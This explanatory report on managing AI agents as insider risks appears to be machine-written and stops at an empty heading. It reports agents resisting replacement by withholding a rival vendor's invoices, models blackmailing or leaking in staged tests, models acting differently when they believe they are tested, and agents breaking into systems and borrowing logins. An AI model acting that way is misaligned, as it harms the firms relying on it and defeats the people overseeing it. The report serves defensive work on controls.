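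Carlucci and colleagues admit that different analysts would probably draw different structures and find different hazards. They also decline to rank the hazards they found, because they lack data on how often each might occur and how much harm it would do. The manufacturer can use STPA to establish that an unpaid invoice is unacceptable and to identify which safeguard would catch it, but the method does not produce a likelihood figure for the risk register.

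## Insider-risk programmes and the AI agent as insider

Companies dealt with harm from trusted people long before they had AI agents. A payments clerk can divert money without breaking into anything, and most defences against outsiders would miss this. Large organisations therefore run insider-risk programmes, which combine checks on staff, monitoring and limits on access. The manufacturer could extend its programme to the procurement agent instead of building a new one, but some measures depend on facts about people that may not hold for software.

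### Who counts as an insider

The seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021), from the CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University, defines an insider as an individual who has or had authorised access to an organisation's critical assets. The harm an insider causes may be malicious or unintentional. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) uses similar definitions, but its *Insider Threat Mitigation* also counts people with knowledge of an organisation's resources as insiders, and its *Defining Insider Threats* includes complacent acts among the harmful ones.

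The procurement agent meets these definitions except for the words "individual" and "person". *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) finds the same wording in most of the US government's insider-risk policies. The memo comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and the AI Policy Network. It warns that these policies may not cover AI models, even though the US military now runs such models on classified networks.

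CISA revised its insider guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020, but did not close this gap. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people. Some of the security executives quoted in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) want programmes to cover agents as well. One, Rex Booth of the identity-security company SailPoint, already counts agents as insiders.

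In October, CISA, NIST and the National Security Agency did address agents, setting out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, handling and reporting incidents involving rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*). A company that follows both documents could end up with an insider-risk team that watches only people and an incident team that deals with agents only after something has gone wrong.

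### How a programme treats a payments clerk

Before the manufacturer hires a clerk, it checks the person's references and perhaps their criminal record. It then gives the clerk access only to the systems the job requires. Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive transaction alone, so large payments need a second person's approval. Software records what the clerk does and builds a baseline of normal activity, so that unusual activity stands out. Managers look for behavioural indicators such as threats, disputes with colleagues or sudden money trouble.

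If something looks wrong, a team investigates. CISA recommends drawing that team from security, legal, human resources and operations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks*. When the clerk leaves, the company removes their access, ideally on the same day.

Some of the 22 practices that Gardner and colleagues recommend are meant to stop people from becoming a risk at all, for example by dealing with conflicts at work, reducing stress and giving staff positive reasons to be loyal. The advice draws on more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. No court will convict an AI agent, so the collection will not show how agents go wrong unless its maintainers change the criteria for including incidents.

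### Access, logs and removal

Least privilege carries over well to AI agents. It may even be easier to apply to them than to employees, who may resent narrow permissions or need wider ones to advance their careers.

Logging also carries over. The agent acts only through tools, so the software that runs those tools can record every action, whereas a clerk's phone calls may leave no trace. The records are useful only if they show who acted. In a sponsored post published by the professional association ISACA, the training company QA points out that many agents run with the permissions of the employee who uses them. If the procurement agent used a clerk's login, an investigator could not tell which of them had acted, so the agent needs its own login.

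The company can remove the agent's access in minutes if it knows which credentials the agent holds and which other agents it has started. A replacement clerk would be a different person, but the manufacturer might replace the agent with another vendor's product and find that it runs on the same model, and so has much in common with the old agent. The incident record should therefore name the model and its version as well as the product.

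CISA's revised guide adds advice on employees who leave on bad terms, and the comparison with human employees suggests a remedy for the withheld invoices. No sensible company would let a clerk process bills from the firm about to replace that clerk. The manufacturer could apply the same conflict-of-interest rule to the agent and send the new vendor's invoices to a person as soon as it decides to switch. It can do this without deciding whether the agent "minds" being replaced.

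Investigators can question an employee and check the answers against other evidence to judge the employee's honesty. They can also question an AI agent, but its answer is newly generated text and may not reflect what produced the original action. Unlike with an employee, they can put copies of the agent in the same situation a hundred times and count how often the action recurs. To do this, investigators need the exact model version, instructions, memory and incoming messages, so someone has to save these before the agent is shut down or reset.

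### Baselines and warning signs

A clerk who opens the contract archive at three in the morning stands out. An agent works at all hours, so the monitoring team learns nothing from the time of access, and a jump in activity may be due only to more invoices arriving. The QA post lists predictable hours and known roles among the assumptions of insider programmes that don't hold for agents.

The manufacturer can still build a baseline from behaviour that matters for the job, such as how often the agent queries each vendor's invoices or which records it opens before a payment. But if the agent has favoured one vendor since its first day, the monitoring will treat that favouritism as normal. This weakness is less serious with people, because a company can compare one clerk with the rest of the department. Comparing the agent with other copies will not help if they all do the same thing. The old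 baseline may also no longer describe the agent after the supplier updates the model.

Behavioural indicators can also be used for AI agents if the company looks at conduct and ignores mood. Reasonable warning signs would include repeatedly attempting an action that the payment system has refused, searching for other people's credentials, and leaving messages for other agents. OpenAI's agents left such messages two months before the break-in at Hugging Face. None of these signs proves that something is wrong, and a clerk who retries a refused payment is usually just busy, but the team can use them to decide where to look first.

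### Vetting by testing

A background check only lets a company infer what a job applicant might do from what they have done elsewhere. An AI agent has no references, but the company can test it in ways it could never test an applicant. For example, the company can leave the finance manager's login within reach of a thousand copies of the agent and count how many use it.

Pistillo and colleagues recommend tests of this kind, set in the circumstances where the model will work and designed to provoke misuse of its access. They also want continuous monitoring, and controls that would prevent harm even if a model got past both the tests and the monitoring. Their proposal follows the US government's move from one-off clearance decisions to continuous vetting of staff. They add that a programme should define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. For the manufacturer, one such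 rule could be that an agent caught using someone else's login loses its payment rights until a person has reviewed the case.

The tests are weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* compares such a model to an employee who has absorbed a slightly wrong version of the company's goals. The employee seems loyal, does good work and passes every audit, and causes trouble only in a situation the auditors never thought to examine. A model like this could pass its tests without hiding anything, because the tests missed the relevant situation. A model that recognises tests is a worse problem, because testing it in more situations may not help.

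### The Agentic Misalignment experiments

The best-known experiments on AI models as insider threats come from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. It tested 16 models from several developers in invented companies. In the main scenario, a model managing a company's email learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. The researchers counted how often the model used the affair to blackmail the executive.

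Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a second scenario, the model could leak confidential documents to a competitor whose aims matched its assigned goal. Models from every developer tested chose harmful insider behaviour in at least some cases. The models stopped blackmailing and leaking when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between their goal and the company's. Telling them not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not end it.

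These rates do not estimate what an agent would do in an ordinary company. Anthropic had removed the harmless options, so the model had to choose between failing and causing harm, and had put the affair and the shutdown close together in a short set of emails. A reader of fiction would guess that the affair was meant as leverage, and a model trained on a lot of fiction might do the same. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use. The experiments showed that models could take these actions without anyone asking them to, a possibility many companies had not considered.

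When Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so the belief may not account for the whole gap. Even so, this result matters more for vetting than the headline rates, because it suggests that if a company's test looks like a test, the measured rate could be far too low.

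Newer models did much better in the same scenarios. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost none of this behaviour, although some of it returned when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which studies a prompting method meant to improve models' ethical reasoning, repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios. Every model it tested refused to pass files to the competitor, with or without the method. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused, except in some answers that hit the length limit before finishing. The paper interprets these unfinished answers as refusals in progress, which is plausible but not certain.

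Because hardly any model misbehaved, the replication could not show whether the prompting method helped. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less widely known scenarios. The original scenario has been public since mid-2025, so developers can train against it or their models can recognise it. Passing it is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would behave in a situation with no well-known test, such as one where it could hold back a competitor's invoices.

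Pistillo and colleagues also note that an agent that misbehaves in a controlled test may not do so in use. A month after their memo, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents were trying to pass an assigned test, not to avoid being replaced, so the incident supports the general worry about insiders more than it supports the blackmail scenario.

### Deterrence, grievance and money

A clerk who considers stealing has to weigh the money against losing a job, a reputation and perhaps their freedom, but the procurement agent has no salary or career to lose. A company can write "violations will lead to shutdown" into the agent's instructions. This may change its behaviour, as any text in its context may, but the company would have to test whether it helps. In Anthropic's experiments, the prospect of replacement was one of the conditions that produced harmful behaviour, so the threat could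 make violations more likely.

Grievance and financial stress are also hard to apply to an AI agent. Gardner and colleagues list the most common stressors in their cases, and human resources can respond to them with mediation, counselling or a pay advance. An agent has no debts, and a company that monitored its agent's emails for signs of resentment would be measuring a writing style. The nearest equivalent to a stressor may be a task the agent cannot complete by permitted means. OpenAI attributed part of its agents' behaviour to impossible tasks. A deputy who can approve large payments during the finance manager's leave would partly relieve this pressure on the procurement agent, as a good manager does for an overloaded clerk.

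### Two agents and one payment

Separation of duties is harder to judge. Suppose the manufacturer lets the procurement agent propose payments and has a second agent approve them. Each agent has its own login, and the payment system requires both logins for every payment. An auditor who looked only at the permissions would find the duties properly separated, even though both agents run on the same model.

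Requiring a second person to approve a clerk's work protects a company in two ways. The approver is unlikely to make the same mistake as the clerk, and a dishonest clerk has to recruit the approver, who may refuse and report the attempt. If the clerk and the approver are both copies of one AI model, the company may have neither protection.

The first case is mistakes, where each agent again misses 5% of bad payments. In practice, their errors are likely to fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the rate at which two models make the same mistake in terms of their error rates and the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If both agents have the same error rate *p* and the correlation is *ρ*, both accept a bad payment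 with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *p* gives the second agent's error rate on the bad payments the first wrongly accepted, *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*).

| Correlation between errors | Share of the first agent's bad payments that the second also approves |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5% |
| 0.26 | 30% |
| 0.36 | 39% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 100% |

The two middle values are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one of their methods, 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. They asked 15 downloadable models to judge factual statements, so the figures illustrate the size of the effect and do not predict errors on invoices. Every pair also contained two different models. Two copies of one model differ only in their instructions, their inputs and the randomness in their output, so their correlation could well be higher.

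Buying the second agent from another vendor helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model sold by Google and one sold by Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of such cases, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, so a buyer cannot assume that a second vendor is supplying a different model.

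Adding more agents does not solve the problem either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the judgements of nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models carried about as much information as two independent voters. On the first set of sentences, they were right 91% of the time when all nine agreed, whereas independent voters of the same quality would almost always have been right. By the same measure, human annotators counted as four to six independent voters. Some shared errors were likely because the sentences were often ambiguous, but Kohli found that difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

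Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families barely changed how often both accepted a false statement. With one method the rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Their models made many errors, so accuracy mattered about as much as correlation. Correlation matters more in the 5% example, where lowering it from 0.36 to 0.26 would stop about a quarter of the bad payments that now get through.

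Besides testing both agents on faulty payments, the manufacturer can use a check that does not require knowing the correct answers. Each agent judges two opposite statements, for example that an invoice matches its purchase order and that it does not. An agent that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if both agents accept both, they share an error. The check misses any invoice on which both agents accept only the false statement, so passing it does not rule out shared errors.

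The rule is also meant to prevent fraud, and there is less evidence about that. If training left the model with an aim its owner would reject, both copies have that aim, and neither has to risk approaching the other to collude. Copies do not always act alike, as when one agent refused to join the Hugging Face intrusion. But no agent there is known to have alerted a person, which the company would be relying on the second agent to do.

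An outsider's prompt injection might also work on both agents if they read the same email. This risk is the easiest to reduce. The approving agent can work only from the purchase order and the delivery record, taken from systems the first agent cannot edit. It then never sees the outsider's text, and it has information that the first agent may have misread. The manufacturer therefore benefits more from giving the two agents different evidence than from giving them different names.

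The second agent will still catch errors caused by randomness in the output, and it prevents someone who steals one login from completing a payment alone. The arrangement therefore counts as two logins, but for large payments it should not count as two people. DTEX recommends "guardian agents", which supervise other agents and can block their actions, and adds that the guardians need governance of their own. The manufacturer should ask a seller of such a product which model it runs on. A human approver adds little protection if they approve 300 proposals a day without opening them.

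### Whether the comparison with staff misleads

Some people who want insider programmes to cover agents also say that agents are quite unlike staff. DTEX denies that agents form grievances, and the QA post says agents can cause a catastrophe without a motive. A critic can argue further that the word "insider" encourages the wrong habits. A manager has good reason to trust a clerk more after ten honest years, because the clerk's character is unlikely to change overnight. But the supplier can change an agent's model overnight, and the old model's record is then a poor guide to how the new one will behave. The comparison also encourages people to treat each agent as a separate insider, although a fault in the model may affect every copy at once.

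Pistillo and colleagues invite this criticism by calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. Their own recommendations treat the two differently, because they include testing a model with hundreds of staged temptations before deployment, and employers don't test new employees this way.

The usual reply, that companies need the insider comparison only for its controls and can leave out the psychology, holds for least privilege, logging and the removal of access. These controls already have to work on a clerk whose motives nobody knows. The reply fails for separation of duties, which looks like a rule about permissions but assumes that the two approvers can disagree. Before the manufacturer applies a staff control to the agent, it has to check what the control assumes about the person subject to it.

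## Asset inventories that record what an AI agent can do

People who compile an asset inventory usually assume that the software on it does nothing on its own initiative. They want to know what the company owns, what losing it would cost and whom to call when it breaks. That is enough for the manufacturer's payment system, but a fully accurate entry of the same kind for the procurement agent could omit the fact that the agent can pay out $10,000 at a time.

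### What an AI agent adds as property

An ordinary entry has four main fields. The owner is the person responsible for the asset, and the location is where it runs or is stored. The value is how much the business depends on it, and the classification is how sensitive it is. The manufacturer's contract archive, for example, might belong to the head of purchasing, sit on the company's own server, and be rated "high" in value and classified as "confidential".

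An AI agent needs more than one line in an asset inventory because its parts can have different owners and locations. One part is the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Another is the connectors, the software that links the agent to email, the archive and the payment system.

| Part | What the manufacturer could lose |
|---|---|
| Weights | A thief copies the model, or someone alters its behaviour |
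| Instructions | A supplier learns how the company negotiates |
| Memory | Suppliers' details leak, or someone plants false notes |
| Connectors | The agent stops working, or sends data to the wrong place |
| Credentials | Someone else makes payments as the agent |
| Logs | Nobody can reconstruct a disputed payment |

In a talk abstract published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, writes that companies are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their incident plans. His list of what responders now have to inventory includes models, training data and vector stores, which are databases that let a system search text by meaning. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) adds test results, which are easy to overlook. A report on where a model fails is as useful to an attacker as it is to the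 model's owner.

Whether the weights belong in the inventory depends on how the manufacturer gets its model. If it runs the model on its own servers, it holds the weights as a file and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It can also compute a hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. When the model is free to download, a thief gains little by copying it, but tampering still matters. Copying matters more if the manufacturer has trained the model further on its own contracts, because a model memorises some of its training data and an outsider may recover part of it by studying the model's answers.

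If the manufacturer rents the model through an interface, it sends text to the supplier's servers and gets text back. The supplier owns the weights and has to protect them. The manufacturer cannot compute their hash or prevent the supplier from replacing them. Once the supplier retires a version, investigators can no longer rerun an old incident on it. The manufacturer usually still owns the other five parts, although the supplier may keep copies of what the agent has read.

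### The case for starting from assets

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel argue that threat modelling for AI should begin with parts like these instead of a list of attacks. A team that uses a catalogue such as MITRE's ATLAS checks whether each step of each attack would work against its product. It has to repeat the check for every new attack, and it needs to see inside every system involved, which a company that rents its model cannot do.

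Their alternative has two phases. The team first goes through its AI assets and records what an adversary could do to each. For anything that came from outside, it also records an assumption and the reason for it. It might assume that nobody tampered with a model, because the supplier is well established and many researchers have examined the model. The team then compares this record with a collection of known attacks, each broken down into the assets it involves and the access it needs. An attack is in scope if an adversary could get all of that access. When someone discovers a new attack, the team can reuse the record from the first phase.

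The record uses nine capabilities, which are finer than the usual division into confidentiality, integrity and availability:

| Kind of access | Capabilities, from strongest to weakest |
|---|---|
| Reading | Read the whole asset; read part of it; infer its properties; see only whether and how often someone uses it |
| Writing | Change anything; make limited changes; influence it through another asset; contribute material without reading the rest |
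| Availability | Withhold the asset from others |

Prompt injection fits the capability to contribute well, because a stranger who emails the agent can add to the model's context but cannot read the rest of it.

The same terms can describe what the agent itself could do. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues tell teams to consider adversaries with different levels of access, including insiders, so a team could add the agent to its list of adversaries. The procurement agent can read the whole contract archive and make limited changes to the payment records. It can also withhold incoming invoices from the people who expect them to be paid, which is how it delayed the rival vendor.

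The rest of the method suits the agent less well. In the first phase, the team looks for vulnerabilities that would give an adversary some capability, but the agent doesn't need one because the manufacturer deliberately gave it most of its capabilities. In the second phase, the team compares its record with a collection of known attacks. The team could add "delay a competitor's invoices" to that collection, but only after someone had thought of it. STPA's question about withheld commands is a better way to find that case.

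Their example of an agent has the same limitation. It is a coding assistant that can run certain commands, edit a company's programs and save the changes. They list its command access and credentials as assets alongside its models, but every threat they work through begins with an outsider. Command access is worth protecting from thieves, but the company also has to ask what the assistant itself might do with it. Some of the controls they recommend would help whatever caused the harm, such as requiring human approval before the assistant changes which outside packages a program relies on.

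A supplier's good reputation is some evidence that nobody tampered with a model on its way to the customer, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from OpenAI, one of the best-known developers.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues support their method with worked examples but do not compare teams that used it with teams that used something else. An earlier tool of the same kind has a little evidence from users. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) asked participants to recreate a threat model that security experts had made for a healthcare platform, and the participants found the tool usable. This suggests that ordinary staff can work from a list of AI assets, but it provides little evidence about agents that misbehave unprompted.

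### A two-part entry for the procurement agent

The manufacturer can keep its inventory and give each agent a two-part entry. The property part covers what the company could lose. The details of this example are invented.

| What could be lost | Entry |
|---|---|
| Asset and purpose | Procurement agent, which pays valid supplier invoices by their due dates |
| Business owner | Head of purchasing |
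| Location | Agent software, memory and logs on company servers; model on the supplier's servers |
| Value | High, because without it two clerks would have to process the invoices |
| Classification | Confidential |
| Weights | Rented; hash unknown |
| Instructions | Version 14; two named people may edit them |
| Memory | Supplier contacts and notes on past disputes; nightly backup |
| Connectors | Email, contract archive, supplier database, payment system |
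| Credentials | The agent's own login to each of the four systems |
| Logs | On a server where the agent cannot write |

The action half covers what the agent could do, whether by mistake, under an outsider's direction or for some other reason.

| What the agent could do | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's release of 2 November |
| Tools | Read and send email, search contracts, edit supplier notes, approve payments of up to $10,000 |
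| Reachable systems | The four connected systems; the finance manager's login, until IT removed that access on 9 November |
| Agents it can call | None directly, but the pricing agent reads its supplier notes and can change suppliers' bank details |
| Test evidence | 1,000 staged runs on 12 November with a manager's login within reach; the agent used it in 4; model release of 2 November, instructions version 14 |
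| Accountable owner | Finance manager, who approved the access and reviews it after any change |
| Means of stopping it | Two people on call can cancel its right to pay in the payment system; a clerk then releases payments by hand |

The inventory lists tools and reachable systems in separate fields because an agent may be able to reach systems that nobody meant to give it access to. The team should fill in the reachable systems field by testing the agent's login on the company's systems, since the design documents show only the intended access. The field must also include shared services, because OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through them.

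The field for other agents can greatly extend an agent's recorded reach. The procurement agent has no tool for changing a supplier's bank details, but the pricing agent does, and it acts on notes that the procurement agent writes. If *D*(*a*) is everything agent *a* can access directly, its full reach *R*(*a*) is *D*(*a*) together with *R*(*b*) for every agent *b* that may act on *a*'s messages. The team follows these links until it finds no new systems. The pricing agent might ignore the note, so the result is an upper limit, which makes it the right measure for judging the worst case.

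The two owners are different people because the head of purchasing wants invoices paid on time and would be reluctant to switch the agent off at the end of the month. The finance manager is accountable for the money and has less to lose from a pause.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) supports having a field for stopping the agent. One of its ten practices is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity, and another is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. The paper defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed, and that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The borrowed login fits this definition. The withheld invoices probably do too, because the policies may be implicit. The hijacking does not,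 because an outsider directed it. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but add that the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

### Where the two halves conflict

The agent's value is recorded as "high", so the IT department might protect it by running two copies on separate servers and setting each to restart automatically after a failure. But if a clerk notices strange payments at night and switches off one server, the other copy keeps running. To stop the agent, someone has to act on something both copies depend on, such as their permission to make payments. The company can reduce this conflict between keeping the agent available and being able to stop it by setting its availability target for invoice payment instead of for the agent, so that a clerk can meet the target by releasing payments by hand while the agent is off.

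Backups cause a similar problem. Restoring last night's memory is the quickest way to get a failed agent working again, but it may also restore a planted instruction or a note from another agent. Wiping the memory avoids that but destroys evidence. The manufacturer would do better to save a copy for investigators and restart the agent with notes that a person has checked.

The inventory entry is sensitive because it lists what the agent can access and which tests it failed, which would help an outsider choose an attack. On-call staff need to be able to read the entry at any hour, so the company can't restrict access too tightly. But it can keep the entry out of the document stores the agent searches and prevent the agent from editing it.

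Supplier updates are the hardest case. Suppose the inventory lists the agent's model only as "current version", and the supplier replaces the model overnight. An auditor would find nothing out of date, because the agent's name, owner, location, login and tools all stay the same. But the 1,000 staged runs tested the old model, and the new one might take the manager's login more or less often.

A contract can require the supplier to offer dated versions and give notice before retiring them. The manufacturer can also run a small fixed set of test cases every day and investigate any marked change in the results, though small differences may be due to chance. The test evidence should expire whenever the model version changes or the manufacturer's own staff rewrite the instructions or add a tool.

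Some updates fix security weaknesses, so refusing them all isn't a solution. The inventory entry records the agent as property to protect, which is a reason to install such a fix at once, but it also records what the agent can do, which is a reason to test the fix first. The manufacturer can install it and have a clerk release all payments until the tests are done.

### What the NIST profile asks for

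Companies often build their inventories around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and NIST is writing a voluntary guide to applying that framework to AI. It published a preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), in December 2025. The draft gives advice for each outcome in the framework under three headings. "Secure" covers protecting a company's AI systems, "Defend" using AI for cyber defence, and "Thwart" resisting attacks that use AI.

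The procurement agent falls under "Secure", where Megas and colleagues write that standard practices apply to software inventories and warn that AI inside purchased products can be hard to identify. The manufacturer needs their advice under "Defend", which is that inventories should include models, interfaces, keys, agents and data, with "their integrations and permissions". A company that followed the draft literally would keep a fuller entry for an agent that looks for intruders than for one that makes purchases. It makes more sense to apply the "Defend" advice to both.

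The draft makes two other useful recommendations under "Secure". It calls for new classifications for AI systems, although its reason, that they depend on resources such as training data, treats them as property. It also recommends separating the network traffic of AI tools from that of people and ordinary automated processes. The manufacturer could use records of the AI traffic to check the inventory field for reachable systems against the systems the agent has actually contacted.

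The December text is still the latest. NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" after three working sessions in April and May 2026. (NIST has replaced "AI" in the project's name with "SI", for super intelligence.) *Reflections from the Second NIST Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) records more than 1,400 comments and a request for more examples involving agents. According to NIST, participants mentioned insider threats posed by AI as a concern, so the next draft may deal with agents more directly.

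### What an AI bill of materials covers

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, which helps a company quickly find out whether it uses one with a newly discovered flaw. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the extension of these lists to AI to 2023, when CISA said that they should cover AI models and the data those models depend on. The G7 countries' cyber security agencies set out a shared plan in BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

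The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) turned the plan into a list of 50 minimum elements on 12 May 2026. The elements fall into seven groups: the document itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance. They add to the general elements for any software, which CISA and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 elements are not mandatory, and ANSSI expects them to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

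Most of the elements record facts about property, such as a dataset's origin or a model's licence. The elements and the asset-management rows of NIST's draft only partly cover the half of the manufacturer's entry that lists what the agent can do.

| Field in the action half | NIST draft, asset management | G7 minimum elements |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Models, under "Defend" | Version, date of last update and hash |
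| Tools | Integrations, under "Defend" | Tools the system uses |
| Reachable systems | Permissions, under "Defend"; data flows | Data flows, including to outside services |
| Agents it can call | Agents, under "Defend" | Communication protocols between agents, as an example |
| Test evidence | None | Security measurements, such as resistance to manipulation |
| Accountable owner | None | The producers of the system and the model, but not the customer's responsible manager |
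| Means of stopping it | None | None, although uptime is an example of a performance figure |

Even the elements for model version may not identify the model. The author of the bill of materials should record the version as unknown if the producer gives none, and the hash as unknown if the author cannot access the model file. A company renting a model could therefore have a complete bill of materials that would look the same after the supplier replaced the model.

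The working group considered adding an element for how much a system decides on its own but left it out, noting that countries might handle autonomy differently, for instance through safety requirements. In favour of the element, the group wrote that it could help a company assess the impact of a damaging compromise, though even this argument concerned an agent that someone else had taken over.

The manufacturer can still ask its supplier for a bill of materials and copy the model version, update date and data flows into its own inventory entry. The manufacturer itself has to fill in the rest of the section on what the agent can do, because the supplier does not know which logins the agent holds or who is on call to revoke the agent's permission to make payments.

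## Access reviews for AI agents

The manufacturer's inventory lists the logins that the procurement agent has, and an access review checks whether the agent should still have them. Companies designed these reviews for employees, who join, change jobs and leave slowly enough that a check every few months is enough.

### How a normal review works

In a typical review, a manager receives a list of people and their permissions and confirms or denies each one. Software can then remove whatever the reviewer denied, according to Microsoft's training material. ManageEngine's *How to manage permissions using access reviews in Microsoft Entra ID* gives review intervals of one to six months, and the reviewer may also be the person in charge of an application or group.

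Reviewers often do this badly. According to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID Gets AI-Powered Tool to Streamline Access Decisions*, they face too many decisions with too little information. Microsoft sells an AI tool that recommends a decision, based partly on whether the person has signed in recently, resembles the others who hold the permission, or has left the company. These signals are good for finding access that a clerk no longer needs. But the procurement agent signs in all day and never leaves the company, so the same signals would nearly always favour keeping its access.

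### Why agents fit the list badly

An agent may not appear on the list if it uses an employee's account. *Back to the Future*, a post by two NIST identity specialists, describes employees giving their own credentials to agents as a common pattern. An agent on an employee's computer may also run under that employee's account, and some agents can ask for a password in the middle of a task. If the finance manager had lent the procurement agent a login, the review would show only the finance manager, who legitimately needs to approve large payments. The reviewer would correctly confirm the permission and unknowingly renew the agent's access.

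Agents that share a login also share its permissions. If one agent reads contracts, another approves payments and a third edits supplier records, each agent can do all three. A reviewer cannot take payment rights away from the first agent without also taking them from the second, which needs them. NIST adds that many agents use long-lived keys that work for anyone who obtains them, so even a correct list of agents may not cover everyone with access.

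Some agents also start helpers that exist only for one task. Suppose the procurement agent starts 30 a day and each runs for ten minutes. In 90 days, 2,700 helpers would start and finish, and a reviewer checking the accounts on the last day might find none of them.

The agent can also take many actions between reviews. If it handles 200 invoices a day and takes 25 actions on each, it takes 5,000 actions a day, or 450,000 in a 90-day review cycle. The reviewer has to judge the agent's permissions, not read every log entry, but a mistaken permission remains usable for the whole cycle. If the agent misused a permission in one action out of 100,000, the company should expect four or five misuses before the next review. Weekly reviews would still leave 35,000 actions between checks and would take far more of the reviewer's time.

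### The confused deputy

Even a reviewer with a complete list can approve an agent's permissions correctly and still leave the company exposed, because the agent can become a confused deputy, using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. This happened in the $9,500 hijacking, but it can also happen without an attacker.

Suppose a marketing assistant who has no access to the contract archive emails the procurement agent to ask what the company pays for a part. The agent searches the archive with its own login. The archive's software confirms that the agent may search and returns the price, which the agent includes in its reply. The check worked as designed, but it didn't cover whether the assistant was allowed to know the price.

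OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised. It tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. One way to do so is to pass the requester's identity along with every request and allow an action only if both the agent and the requester are permitted to take it. Under that rule, the assistant's request would fail.

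Applying this rule strictly to invoices would block every payment, because no supplier has the right to make the manufacturer pay. The agent has to pay on the finance manager's authority, under the manager's conditions, and treat the supplier's email only as evidence of a possible debt. The payment system therefore has to check identities and also facts, such as whether there is a matching order and delivery record.

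### What would have to change

Most proposals start by giving each agent its own identity. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, treats agents as "first-class identities", meaning that they hold their own accounts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and want systems to refuse any agent that isn't listed. Staff should regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running, because reviewers can't question the permissions of an agent that isn't on the list.

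Each identity also needs a named human owner who understands the agent's job and can answer the reviewer's questions. For short-lived helpers, reviewing the template that creates them makes more sense than reviewing each copy. The owner would decide which permissions any helper may receive and how long it may run.

Expiring credentials remove access that people forget to revoke. The agencies recommend replacing permanent keys with ones that expire when the job is complete, and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a stolen key, but it does little to stop an agent from misusing a key before it expires.

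Authorising each action separately addresses the problem of volume. The agencies recommend a central service that decides on every request as it arrives, instead of a single check at deployment or start-up. Managers would then review the rules this service applies, which is a much better use of their time than sampling 450,000 actions. The service can refuse a payment to an unfamiliar account, but it would not catch the withheld invoices.

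Finally, the reviewer has to check combinations of permissions, because permissions that are harmless enough separately can be harmful together. For example, an agent that can both read contracts and email people outside the company could send one supplier's prices to another. An agent with 12 permissions has 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, too many to review by hand, so the company needs a short list of combinations that it will not allow.

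### Meta's Rule of Two

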